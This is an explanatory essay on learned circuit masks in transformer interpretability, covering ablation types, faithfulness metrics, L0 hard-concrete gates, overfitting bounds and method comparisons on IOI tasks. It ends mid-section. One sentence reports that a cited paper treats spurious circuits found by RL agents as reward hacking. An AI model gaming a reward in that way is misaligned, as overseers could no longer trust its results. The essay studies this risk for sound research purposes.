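# Testing learned circuit masks for overfitting: held-out prompts, L0 penalties and faithfulness–size curves

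## Circuits, masks, and the difference between imitating a task and recovering a mechanism

A language model computes its output through a long chain of numerical operations that no person designed individually. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internals to work out what procedure those operations carry out. Much of this work concerns circuits, small parts of a network that researchers believe perform one task, such as identifying who receives a gift in a sentence. Researchers first found circuits by hand and later automated the search. One family of automated methods freezes the model's weights and trains a mask, a list with one number per connection, where 1 keeps the connection and 0 removes it. Training drives most of these numbers to 0 while keeping the model's output on the task close to the original. The remaining connections are the proposed circuit.

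Training fits the mask to a set of example prompts, so a mask can score well without showing how the model works. To check for this, researchers have proposed scoring the circuit on prompts that weren't used in training or that have a different form, comparing methods at every circuit size, and adding an L0 penalty for each connection the mask keeps. How much these checks can establish depends on how a circuit is defined and what its score measures.

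### A transformer as a graph

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Two kinds of component act on the stream. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at a single token. Every component reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component i as

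y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)),

where y_0 is the initial encoding of the text and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components.

The input is a sum of contributions, one from each earlier component. An edge from component j to component i is j's contribution to i's input. Attention heads have three inputs. The query and key determine which tokens a head draws on, and the value determines what it copies. Most recent work gives each input its own edges. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads. That makes 66 pairs of layers, with 144 pairs of heads for each and three inputs per pair of heads, or 28,512 edges between heads alone.

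The intact model is the graph with all its edges, and a circuit is a subset of that graph. Some studies choose whole components and keep all their outgoing edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this the weaker test, since a component can then use connections that the search never selected.

### Indirect object identification

Most experiments on learned masks use one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced to circuit research in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to continue a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the store, John handed a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once.

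Each prompt has a counterfactual, a copy with a small change that alters the answer. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the right continuation becomes "John". If a new name such as "Bob" replaces it, "Mary" and "John" are equally good answers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides eight counterfactuals for every IOI prompt and uses the "Bob" kind to test circuits.

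The order of the first two names can also vary. Researchers call the example above ABBA because its names run Mary, John, John, Mary, where A is the right answer. The prompt "After John and Mary reached the store, John handed a drink to" has the same answer, but its order is BABA.

### What replaces a removed edge

A component that loses an incoming edge still needs some input to replace the missing signal. Supplying a substitute is called ablation, and three kinds of substitute are common.

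Zero ablation replaces an edge's signal with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may depend on the edge's average signal as a constant. Mean ablation instead uses the edge's average signal over a set of reference prompts, which removes only what varies between prompts. Counterfactual ablation runs the intact model on the twin prompt and uses the edge's signal from that run.

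The choice of ablation changes what the circuit has to do. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include the parts that establish that a name should come next. Under mean ablation over similar sentences, the averaged activations already supply that information, and the circuit only has to choose between names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation. The choice of twin matters in the same way. The "Bob" twin has the same place, object and first two names as the original, so the removed edges still carry this information, and only signals that depend on the repeated name differ.

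### Two ways to score a circuit

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the intact model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions. It is the sum over all tokens y of p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y)), where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the intact model and the circuit assign to y. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

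Suppose the intact model gives Mary a probability of 0.7, John 0.1 and all other words together 0.2, while the circuit gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If we treat the other words as one outcome, the divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.2), or about 0.236 − 0.110 + 0 = 0.126.

The other measure uses only the two candidate names. A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the logit difference m is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

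f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where C is the circuit and "empty" is the model with every edge ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the intact model's logit difference, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit at all. Take m(model) = 3.5 and m(empty) = 0.5. A circuit with m(C) = 2.9 then scores 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. The ratio has no fixed limits. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.1 scores 1.2, and one with −0.1 scores −0.2. Mueller and colleagues also plot f against circuit size and summarise the curve by two areas, CPR and CMD.

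The two measures can disagree. Suppose the intact model again gives Mary 0.7 and John 0.1, and a circuit gives them 0.35 and 0.05, leaving 0.6 for other words. The odds between the names are still 7 to 1, so m(C) = m(model) and f is 1. But the KL divergence is 0.335, more than twice that of the earlier circuit, because this circuit is only half as likely as the model to produce either name.

Miller and colleagues and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* both also point out that averages can hide errors on individual prompts. With the same values for the intact and empty models, a circuit with logit differences of 5.9 on one prompt and −0.1 on another averages 2.9, so it also scores 0.8, even though it overshoots on the first prompt and gives the wrong name on the second.

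### Why a trained mask needs more scrutiny

Wang and colleagues built their IOI circuit by hand, starting from the output. They replaced the signal on each head's direct path to the output with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. They then looked at which tokens the important heads attended to, guessed at each head's job, and tested the guess separately. Some heads, for instance, seemed to copy names, so the researchers passed name tokens through those heads' weights and checked whether the same names came out. They next searched for the heads that fed these "name movers", and so on back toward the input. The result was a readable procedure: detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and copy the name that is left. By the time they measured faithfulness, they already had other evidence for most parts of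 the circuit.

A trained mask comes without that evidence. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, trains a mask entry for every edge by gradient descent. It seeks the circuit with the lowest average KL divergence from the intact model, subject to a minimum sparsity (the share of edges removed). Bhaskar and colleagues also use KL divergence to measure faithfulness. Their main IOI training set holds 200 prompts, while the mask has tens of thousands of adjustable entries. Gradient descent adjusts those entries to lower the divergence, and the objective takes no account of how the intact model reaches its answer. A low final divergence therefore shows mainly that the optimisation worked. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit with perfect faithfulness can still misrepresent the model's computation. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement learning agents to find circuits,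 treats the same danger as reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Ablating the rest of the model leaves a circuit's components computing on partly replaced inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that a circuit can also score well because it suits these replacement signals, regardless of what its components do in an ordinary run.

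Circuits found by hand have some of these problems too. Wang and colleagues also picked heads by their effect on the logit difference, and Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang's team might have included different edges if they had measured faithfulness another way. But a person tests a few dozen heads against guesses about what each one does, while the optimiser adjusts every edge at once to optimise a single number.

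### A toy model with rival rules

A hypothetical model shows how such a search can go wrong. It completes every IOI prompt correctly, always with a logit difference of 3. The discovery set, used to train the mask, contains ten sentences, all in ABBA order. In these sentences, the rules "give the name that is not repeated" and "give the name mentioned first" always produce the same answer.

The model contains four routes from the prompt to the output. The repetition route finds the repeated name and raises the other name's score. The first-name route raises whichever name comes first. The word route links particular words to particular names, such as "store" to Mary, and by chance it has a link that fits each discovery prompt. The backup route also raises the unrepeated name, but its output is zero while the repetition route is active. In the intact model, a cancelling component subtracts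 everything the first-name and word routes contribute, so the whole answer comes from the repetition route.

Now keep one route at a time and set everything else to zero, the cancelling component included. The empty circuit has a logit difference of 0, and the scores are these:

| Route kept | Edges | f, discovery prompts | f, new ABBA prompts | f, BABA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
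| Word | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First name | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Backup | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four circuits are perfectly faithful on the discovery set. The same ambiguity can arise in real circuit searches. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, note that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a model as showing circuit non-uniqueness on a task when two different circuits both stay within a small tolerance of the model's performance.

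The word route shows sample overfitting, since it fits the particular discovery prompts but fails on new prompts of the same kind. The first-name route shows distribution overfitting, since it works on every prompt like those in the discovery set but fails on shifted prompts that the intact model handles, here the BABA sentences. The backup route shows task imitation, since it gives the right name everywhere but uses a computation that the intact model does not. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where "backup name mover" heads take over the copying of names only after someone removes the usual name movers.

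These categories overlap. The word and first-name routes are also imitations, but testing on other prompts exposes them. However, a circuit can fail on shifted prompts without being an imitation. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) argue in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a model may handle different examples of one task by different mechanisms. If a model had one mechanism for ABBA sentences and another for BABA, a circuit trained on ABBA could capture the first mechanism correctly and still fail on BABA.

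### Which test can catch which failure

Held-out prompts drawn from the same source as the discovery set can expose the word route but not the first-name route, because the right name happens to come first in every ABBA sentence. Shifted prompts can expose the first-name route, but only if the tester thinks of a change that makes the two rules give different answers. Changing only the names or places would not do this.

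An L0 penalty discourages the ten-edge word route, but it also favours the two-edge first-name route over the true mechanism, which has four edges. Comparing faithfulness at each size has the same weakness if all the prompts are ABBA, because the first-name route reaches a perfect score with the fewest edges.

Changing the ablation can sometimes expose the same failure as testing on new prompts. Suppose the tester uses signals from the "Bob" twin instead of zeros. The twin has the same first name, so the cancelling component still subtracts Mary, and the first-name circuit's score drops from 1 to 0 even on the discovery prompts. If the twin had three new names, the cancelling component would subtract one of those instead, and the circuit would score 1 again.

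The backup route passes every test that looks only at a circuit's output on more prompts. It would also outperform a random circuit of equal size, a common control, because a few random edges would rarely complete any route. *MechRL* proposes testing necessity by removing the circuit from the intact model and checking whether the behaviour collapses. The toy model answers as before without the backup route, so the test correctly marks that route as unnecessary. But the model also answers as before without the repetition route, because the backup takes over, so the test rejects the real mechanism too. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. Either route alone would fail this criterion, and a circuit would need to include both to pass.

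To tell the two routes apart, a tester has to either examine the signals in an unablated run, where the backup route carries none, or use a model whose mechanism is known from independent evidence.

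## How masks are learned, and what an L0 penalty guarantees

There are too many possible circuits to test each one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when the MLPs, input and output are included, which gives about 5.7 trillion ways to choose just three edges. Mask learning avoids this search by replacing each keep-or-remove decision with a number that gradient descent can adjust gradually.

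### One gate per edge

In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues leave all the model's weights unchanged and give each edge a gate z between 0 and 1. For each prompt, the intact model first runs on the counterfactual twin, and the program stores every component's output. The gated model then runs on the original prompt, where component i computes

y_i = f_i( Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ] ).

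The sum covers all earlier components j. Here y_j is j's output in the current run, ỹ_j is its output on the twin, and z_ji is the gate on the edge from j to i. A gate of 1 passes the current signal and a gate of 0 passes the twin's. If one entry of the signal is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the twin, a gate of 0.4 passes 0.4 · 2.0 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 1.1.

In Edge Pruning, each component needs its own mixture of earlier outputs, so a single residual stream no longer works. The method instead keeps those outputs in a list and sums them separately for each component, using extra memory. Bhaskar and colleagues needed 32 H100 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges.

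Li and Janson warn that if gradient descent adjusts the gates directly, many will settle at whatever intermediate strength gives the lowest loss. A gate of 0.3 leaves it unclear whether the edge belongs to the circuit, and rounding it to 0 or 1 changes the output that training had optimised. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the gate's value, doesn't solve this because it rewards weakening an edge as well as removing it.

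### The hard-concrete gate

The usual solution comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, who wanted to prune networks while training them. They made each gate random, with a distribution that gradient descent can shift. To set a gate, the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid( (ln u − ln(1 − u) + log α) / β ),

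z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · s − 0.1)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The trained number is log α, and raising it makes the gate more likely to be open. The temperature β is fixed at 2/3. The second line stretches s from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1. The clipping is what produces exact zeros and ones. With log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5. A draw of u = 0.1 gives s = 0.036, which stretches to −0.057 and becomes exactly 0.

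The gate is non-zero whenever s exceeds 0.1/1.2, or 1/12. Solving the first line for u gives a closed form for the chance of this:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid( log α − β · ln(0.1/1.1) ) = sigmoid(log α + 1.60).

By the same reasoning, the chance that the gate is exactly 1 is sigmoid(log α − 1.60).

| log α | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
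| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% |

The L0 penalty is a constant λ times the expected number of edges in use, which is the sum of P(z ≠ 0) over all gates. This sum varies smoothly with the log α values, so gradient descent can reduce it. An edge in use counts the same whether its gate is at 0.3 or at 1, so the penalty doesn't favor weakening an edge that stays in the circuit. Training also can't tune an edge to one intermediate strength, because every step draws new gate values.

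Bhaskar and colleagues print the formula as s = sigmoid((1/β) · ln(u/(1 − u)) + log α), with log α outside the division, and they set 1/β to 2/3, where Louizos and colleagues set β itself to 2/3. Moving log α only rescales a trained number, but the printed temperature, β = 1.5, would change how the gates behave, because s concentrates near 0 and 1 only if β is below 1. At log α = 0, a gate would be non-zero 97% of the time instead of 83%, and strictly between 0 and 1 for 95% of the time instead of 66%. At log α = −3, it would be non-zero 29% of the time instead of 20%. The printed formula may be a mistake, since *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which restates the formula of Louizos and colleagues, keeps log α inside the division and divides by β.

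### The loss and the sparsity target

One of the two parts of Edge Pruning's training loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's output. Li and Janson explain why it is better to match the model than the correct answers. A model may perform worse on one task in exchange for doing better on others, so a circuit could outperform the model on that task by leaving out the components that lower its performance. The toy model from the previous section has such a component. A circuit that kept the repetition and first-name routes but dropped the cancelling component would have a logit difference of 6 on ABBA prompts, compared with 3 for the intact model. The KL divergence penalises this discrepancy, which a loss based on correct answers would reward.

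The other part controls size. Louizos and colleagues charge a fixed λ per expected non-zero entry, so the user finds out how large the result is only after training. Bhaskar and colleagues instead choose a target sparsity t and let the charge adjust itself. If r is the mask's current sparsity, they add

λ1 · (t − r) + λ2 · (t − r)²

to the loss. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to lower the total, while gradient ascent adjusts λ1 and λ2 to raise it. The slope of this term with respect to λ1 is t − r. As long as the circuit has more edges than the target allows, λ1 grows, and removing an edge lowers the loss by a larger amount. Once the circuit overshoots the target, λ1 shrinks again. The target itself rises from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps, so edges disappear gradually.

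Bhaskar and colleagues found that runs usually ended slightly below the target, and they recommend setting t above 1, even though a mask cannot remove more than 100% of the edges. They used edge targets of up to 1.1 for GPT-2 small and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B. With t = 1.1, the gap t − r is at least 0.1 whatever the mask does, so λ1 keeps growing throughout training. Only the KL divergence then keeps any edges in the circuit. The target controls how strongly training favors sparsity, and the circuit's final size depends on how the two parts of the loss balance when training ends.

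With edge gates alone, they had trouble reaching high sparsity, so they gave each component its own gate and multiplied it with the gates on the component's outgoing edges. If a component's gate is 0, all its outgoing edges are removed at once. In the paper's main description, the sparsity term covers only the edge gates, though the appendix also lists targets for components, such as 0.72 on IOI. The CodeLlama-13B runs had a separate sparsity term for components.

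At the end, every gate has to become 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues average the gate values and search for the threshold that rounds that fraction of gates up to 1. If the average is 0.03, for example, the top 3% of gates become 1. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding changes some gates substantially, and a score for the circuit is meaningful only if computed after rounding.

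In the main IOI experiment, each of the 3,000 steps uses 32 prompts from a training set of 200, so training uses each prompt about 480 times. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains gates on parts of several sizes, with a fixed sparsity coefficient chosen for each task and model in a few preliminary runs. It makes 500 passes over its training set, which also has 200 prompts. Reusing prompts this heavily is a common cause of overfitting when people train a network's weights.

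### From subnetwork probing to circuits

Hard-concrete gates entered interpretability through work on probing. To test whether a model represents, say, parts of speech, researchers often train a small classifier, or probe, on the model's internal signals. If the probe succeeds, the information may have been in the model, or the probe may have learned the task itself. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) proposed a probe that works mostly by removing parts of the model. They froze the weights of BERT, an earlier language model, and trained hard-concrete gates to set some of those weights to zero so that the remaining network performed the task. Depending on the experiment, each gate controlled a single weight, a neuron or a whole weight matrix. The L0 coefficient stayed at 0 for the first quarter of training, rose steadily over the next half and then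 stayed constant.

This is already a learned mask, but it differs from Edge Pruning. Cao and colleagues trained toward the correct labels, whereas Edge Pruning trains toward the model's own output. They also trained a classification layer on top of the masked model and replaced removed parts with zeros. Conmy and colleagues applied the same kind of gate to whole components in 2023, according to Li and Janson. In 2024, Li and Janson moved the gates to edges, as did Bhaskar and colleagues. An edge mask can keep a component but remove most of its connections, which is much of the reason Edge Pruning can find very sparse circuits.

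Cao and colleagues argued that a mask is a safer probe because it has little capacity to learn a task. They measured capacity as the number of bits needed to write the probe down, with one bit per mask entry. A mask with just 72 entries, one for each large weight matrix in BERT, reached high accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and parsing. A conventional probe, a small neural network, lost much of its accuracy once its size fell to about 20,000 bits. Their 72-bit figure excludes the trained classification layer, so it understates how much they fitted to the data.

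### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson used hard-concrete gates on edges mainly as a baseline for their own method, uniform gradient sampling. For each edge, their method stores a probability θ that estimates how likely the edge is to belong to the best circuit. Each draw sets the gate to a random value between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and otherwise to exactly 0 or exactly 1. Intermediate values occur in 25% of draws when θ is 0.5 and 9% when θ is 0.9, so the method concentrates its sampling on undecided edges.

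Gate values sampled between 0 and 1 provide the training signal. Whether to keep an edge depends on the difference between the loss with the edge and the loss without it. This difference equals the slope of the loss with respect to the gate, averaged over all gate values from 0 to 1, so the slope at one random value is an unbiased estimate of it. Testing edges one at a time would take too long, so Li and Janson sample many at once and assume that their intermediate gate values don't affect each other's estimates much.

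Their penalty is λ per edge, which they interpret as a rule to keep an edge if it lowers the loss by more than λ. The penalty is up to 50% higher for edges of components that have few other edges in the circuit, which favours circuits that pass through fewer components.

Li and Janson also train the replacement signals. In optimal ablation, they replace each removed component's output with a constant, the same for every prompt, and use gradient descent to find the constant that hurts the model's output least. The constants carry no information about individual prompts, but they can still overfit because they are trained on the discovery set. In GPT-2 small, there are 64 trained numbers for each attention head and 768 for each MLP, or more than 18,000 in total, and an L0 penalty on edges does not limit them.

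### DiscoGP: zeros, and a remainder that must fail

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which trains one mask over edges and another over the individual weights inside components. Its gates are exactly 0 or 1 when the model runs. Training uses the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if each gate still had the smooth value it had before rounding.

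DiscoGP replaces whatever it removes with zeros. Yu and colleagues consider other replacements too lenient because removed edges still carry information about the prompt. They compared each edge's signal on IOI prompts with its usual replacements, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for signals that point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.943 for average signals and 0.996 for signals from a corrupted version of the prompt, but only 0.597 for signals from an unrelated sentence.

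These figures do show that removed edges keep most of their signal, but that is partly the purpose of a twin prompt, which preserves everything except the detail under study. Zeros can do harm beyond removing information because, as Li and Janson point out, an unsuitable replacement can also distort what later components compute. They compared zeros with the best constant, which carries no more information about the prompt than zeros do. For the median component on IOI, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much loss as zeros, so most of the damage from zero ablation in that experiment came from the choice of value. A mask trained with zeros therefore has to keep edges that prevent this damage, even if they have nothing to do with choosing between names.

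DiscoGP's loss has three terms:

L = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse.

The fidelity term is the negative log of the probability that the circuit gives to the intact model's most probable answer. The sparsity term is the expected share of weights kept plus the expected share of edges kept, so it works as an L0 penalty. The completeness term applies to the rest of the network, which the program obtains by swapping the mask's 0s and 1s. This term is lowest when the rest of the network spreads its probability evenly over the candidate answers. With two candidate names, it is 0.69 for an even split and 1.20 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

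Unlike Edge Pruning's loss, the completeness term tests what the circuit leaves out. In the toy model, it would tend to put both the repetition route and the backup route in the circuit, because either one would still give the right name if left outside. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion has a similar requirement.

But a network can fail for many reasons once part of it is removed, so its failure is weak evidence that the removed part is the mechanism. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, includes an IOI circuit found by ACDC, an earlier method that tests edges one by one. Under zero ablation, this circuit chose the right name 51.6% of the time and the rest of the network did so 50.6% of the time, both close to guessing. Removing the circuit's edges broke the task even though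 those edges couldn't perform it on their own.

### Counting masks

Fewer kept edges mean fewer possible masks, so it is simple to calculate how far a mask could overfit its discovery set. Suppose a circuit makes an error whenever it prefers a different name from the intact model. Its error rate on the n discovery prompts may be lower than its error rate on all prompts of the same kind. For a single mask chosen without looking at the prompts, this gap exceeds ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

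A trained mask is different, because the optimiser selects it for doing well on these very prompts. To be safe, the bound has to hold for every mask that training could have chosen. There are C(N, k) ways to keep k of N edges, and the chance that at least one of these masks breaks the limit is at most C(N, k) · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

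gap ≤ √( (ln C(N, k) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Learning theorists call this a finite-class or Occam bound. The table applies it to GPT-2 small, with N = 32,491 and δ = 0.05. A circuit of 1,158 edges keeps 3.6% of the edges.

| Edges kept | Prompts | ln C(N, k) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 29.4 | 0.28 |
| 1,158 | 200 | 4,994 | 3.53 |
| 1,158 | 100,000 | 4,994 | 0.16 |
| Any number, mask chosen in advance | 200 | 0 | 0.09 |

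Error rates never exceed 1, so a limit of 3.53 guarantees nothing. With 200 prompts, the limit stays below 1 only for circuits of up to about 54 edges. Lowering the limit to 0.1 for the 1,158-edge circuit would take about 250,000 prompts.

Cao and colleagues' way of counting capacity makes these results easier to understand. Specifying which 1,158 edges a circuit keeps takes about 7,200 bits. The discovery set contains only 200 yes-or-no facts about which name the model prefers, so by this count a mask could have more than enough room to store them all. Specifying three edges takes about 42 bits, far too few to store 200 arbitrary answers.

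The calculation is an illustration that assumes the prompts are independent draws from one source and the circuit's size is fixed in advance. Allowing any size raises the three-edge limit from 0.28 to 0.33 and barely changes the others. The calculation also measures errors as right or wrong, whereas Edge Pruning minimises a KL divergence, which has no upper limit. Most importantly, the bound covers the worst mask of a given size, which gradient descent may never come near, so we can't tell from a useless bound whether a particular circuit overfits.

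The last row of the table also applies to held-out prompts. Training fixes the mask before it is tested on 200 new prompts, so the mask counts as chosen in advance, and its error rate on those prompts is within 0.09 of the true rate, however many edges it has. For circuits of the usual size, a modest held-out set therefore gives a much stronger guarantee than sparsity does.

### What sparsity does in practice

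Louizos and colleagues describe the L0 term as a complexity loss that penalises memorisation. They note that AIC and BIC, two classical criteria for choosing between statistical models, correspond to particular values of λ. Each criterion uses a formula to set the penalty per parameter. In Edge Pruning with a target above 1, that penalty rises until training stops, so it has no such connection to the risk of overfitting.

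Their experiments give some evidence that sparsity reduces overfitting. On CIFAR-100, an image classification benchmark, a network without dropout (a standard method against overfitting) misclassified 21.18% of test images. Dropout lowered the error to 18.85%, and the L0 penalty lowered it to 18.75%. Doubling λ gave 19.04%, so more sparsity was not always better. But the weights trained alongside the gates, and a network with trainable weights has far more ways to memorise its data than a mask on a frozen model.

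A sparsity penalty doesn't separate genuine connections from spurious ones, either. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for circuits by fitting linear regressions with an L1 penalty on the weights. They note that the penalty filters out weak dependencies, including both real but small effects and those that arise because the regression leaves out a relevant component. An L0 penalty on gates has a similar effect, since training tends to drop any edge that lowers the loss by less than λ, whatever that edge does in the intact model.

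An L0 penalty also doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, because gradient descent can stop at a mask from which more edges could be removed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses formal verification to prove that a circuit stays faithful over a range of inputs and replacement signals. It also finds small groups of components where every valid circuit must keep at least one member of each group, which gives a lower limit on circuit size. Some circuits in its experiments met this limit, so they were provably as small as possible, whereas a trained mask comes with no such proof. The searches with stronger guarantees of minimality took longer.

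### Small circuits can still imitate

Even a proof that a circuit has minimal size would not rule out task imitation, because a circuit can be small without being the part that the intact model uses. Adjusting λ can't fix this in the toy model. At any positive λ, the two-edge first-name route has a lower penalized loss than the four-edge repetition route, and at a large enough λ, the empty circuit has an even lower one.

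There is also a reasonable argument for trusting small circuits. A mask can't change any weights, so it can only combine parts that the model already contains. With very few edges, there are few ways to build a procedure that the model doesn't use. If such a circuit reproduces the model's answers, the simplest explanation may be that the model works that way too. Cao and colleagues make a similar case for masks as probes, which they tested by also masking networks with random weights.

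The mask count supports part of this argument. If a three-edge circuit matches the model on 200 discovery prompts, it very probably also matches it on most other prompts of that kind, so it can't be a table of memorised answers. But it could still be a shortcut, which is often shorter than the real procedure. It could also be a backup component. The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small were already in the model, so a mask could use them without adding any new computation.

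Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether their circuits depend on the same edges as the model. They removed the edges of four circuits one at a time, first from the circuit and then from the intact model, and measured how much each output changed. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Removing some other edges changed only the circuit's output, and by less. They suggest that the circuits may lack backup components that protect the intact model when an edge is removed.

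They also trained masks from 12 different random starting points on each of three tasks. The resulting circuits for a task had nearly the same sparsity and KL divergence, but any two of them typically shared only about two thirds to four fifths of their edges. Because the circuits score almost equally on both parts of the training loss, neither the KL divergence nor the L0 penalty can be used to determine which of the unshared edges belong to the mechanism.

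## Comparing methods by faithfulness at each circuit size

Faithfulness alone can't rank two circuits, because keeping more edges usually raises it, and keeping all of them always gives f = 1. A score of 0.9 would be striking for a circuit with 30 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges but unremarkable for one with 30,000. A smaller, less faithful circuit is neither better nor worse overall than a larger, more faithful one.

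To compare methods, researchers run each one at many circuit sizes and plot faithfulness against the number of edges kept. The best attainable curve, called the Pareto frontier, would show how closely the best circuit of each size matches the model. Nobody can compute this frontier for GPT-2 small, but each measured curve gives a lower limit on it, since every point comes from a circuit that someone has found.

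### How to build a curve

Attribution methods need only one ranking of the edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much the logit difference would fall if an edge carried the twin prompt's signal instead of its own. The score for the edge from component j to component i is

(y_j − ỹ_j) · ∂m/∂x_i,

where y_j and ỹ_j are j's outputs on the original prompt and the twin, and ∂m/∂x_i is the slope of the logit difference with respect to i's input. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all edges at once. A positive score marks an edge that helps the right answer, and a negative score marks one that works against it. Since the slope at the original prompt can be a poor guide to the whole change, a variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the twin and the original. Mueller and colleagues use five.

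Keeping more or fewer of the top-ranked edges then gives a circuit of any size. These circuits are nested, so the 1% circuit contains every edge of the 0.5% circuit, even if a different selection would work better at the larger size. The top edges may also fail to form a complete path from input to output. A greedy alternative starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far.

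ACDC and Edge Pruning need a new run for each point on the curve. ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, so each threshold requires another search. Edge Pruning requires another training run for each target sparsity, and since runs don't end exactly on target, the points fall at slightly irregular sizes. The advantage of separate runs is that each mask is chosen for roughly its own size and doesn't have to contain the smaller masks.

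Researchers can also rank edges by their values in a learned mask. Mueller and colleagues did this with uniform gradient sampling (UGS), Li and Janson's method. They trained with a single penalty, λ = 0.001, which they chose from six values on validation prompts, and ranked edges by θ, the estimated probability that an edge belongs to the circuit. All the UGS circuits on their curve therefore come from training at one trade-off between size and faithfulness. If training pushed most θ values close to 0, the order of those edges may be a poor guide to which one to add next.

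### Edge Pruning's curves on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks. Two were versions of IOI, one with a single sentence template and one with 30. Another asks the model to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year, and the last asks it to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. On single-template IOI and the pronoun task, the three methods had similar KL divergences at low sparsity, and Edge Pruning was slightly better at high sparsity. Edge Pruning was much better than the other methods on 30-template IOI and the year task.

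On IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning's circuit at 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8% and had an equally good logit difference. Edge Pruning's circuit keeps 1.2% of the model's 32,491 edges, or about 390, while ACDC's keeps 3.2%, or about 1,040. Bhaskar and colleagues report this as a 2.65-fold reduction.

They also compared the methods at one size, 96.6% sparsity, using 200 discovery prompts:

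| Method | KL divergence | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

If the intact model gave its next word a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.25 would mean that the circuit gives that word a probability of 78%. The circuit's probability would be 40% at a divergence of 0.92 and 3% at 3.47.

Edge Pruning has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the same quantity that the plots measure. But it also did best on all four tasks when Bhaskar and colleagues measured how strongly the circuits preferred right answers to wrong ones, which its training doesn't target directly.

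### CPR and CMD

Two curves can cross, so a benchmark needs some way to reduce each to a number. Mueller and colleagues use two. If k is the share of edges kept and C_k is the method's circuit at that size, the integrated circuit performance ratio is

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk,

and the integrated circuit–model distance is

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

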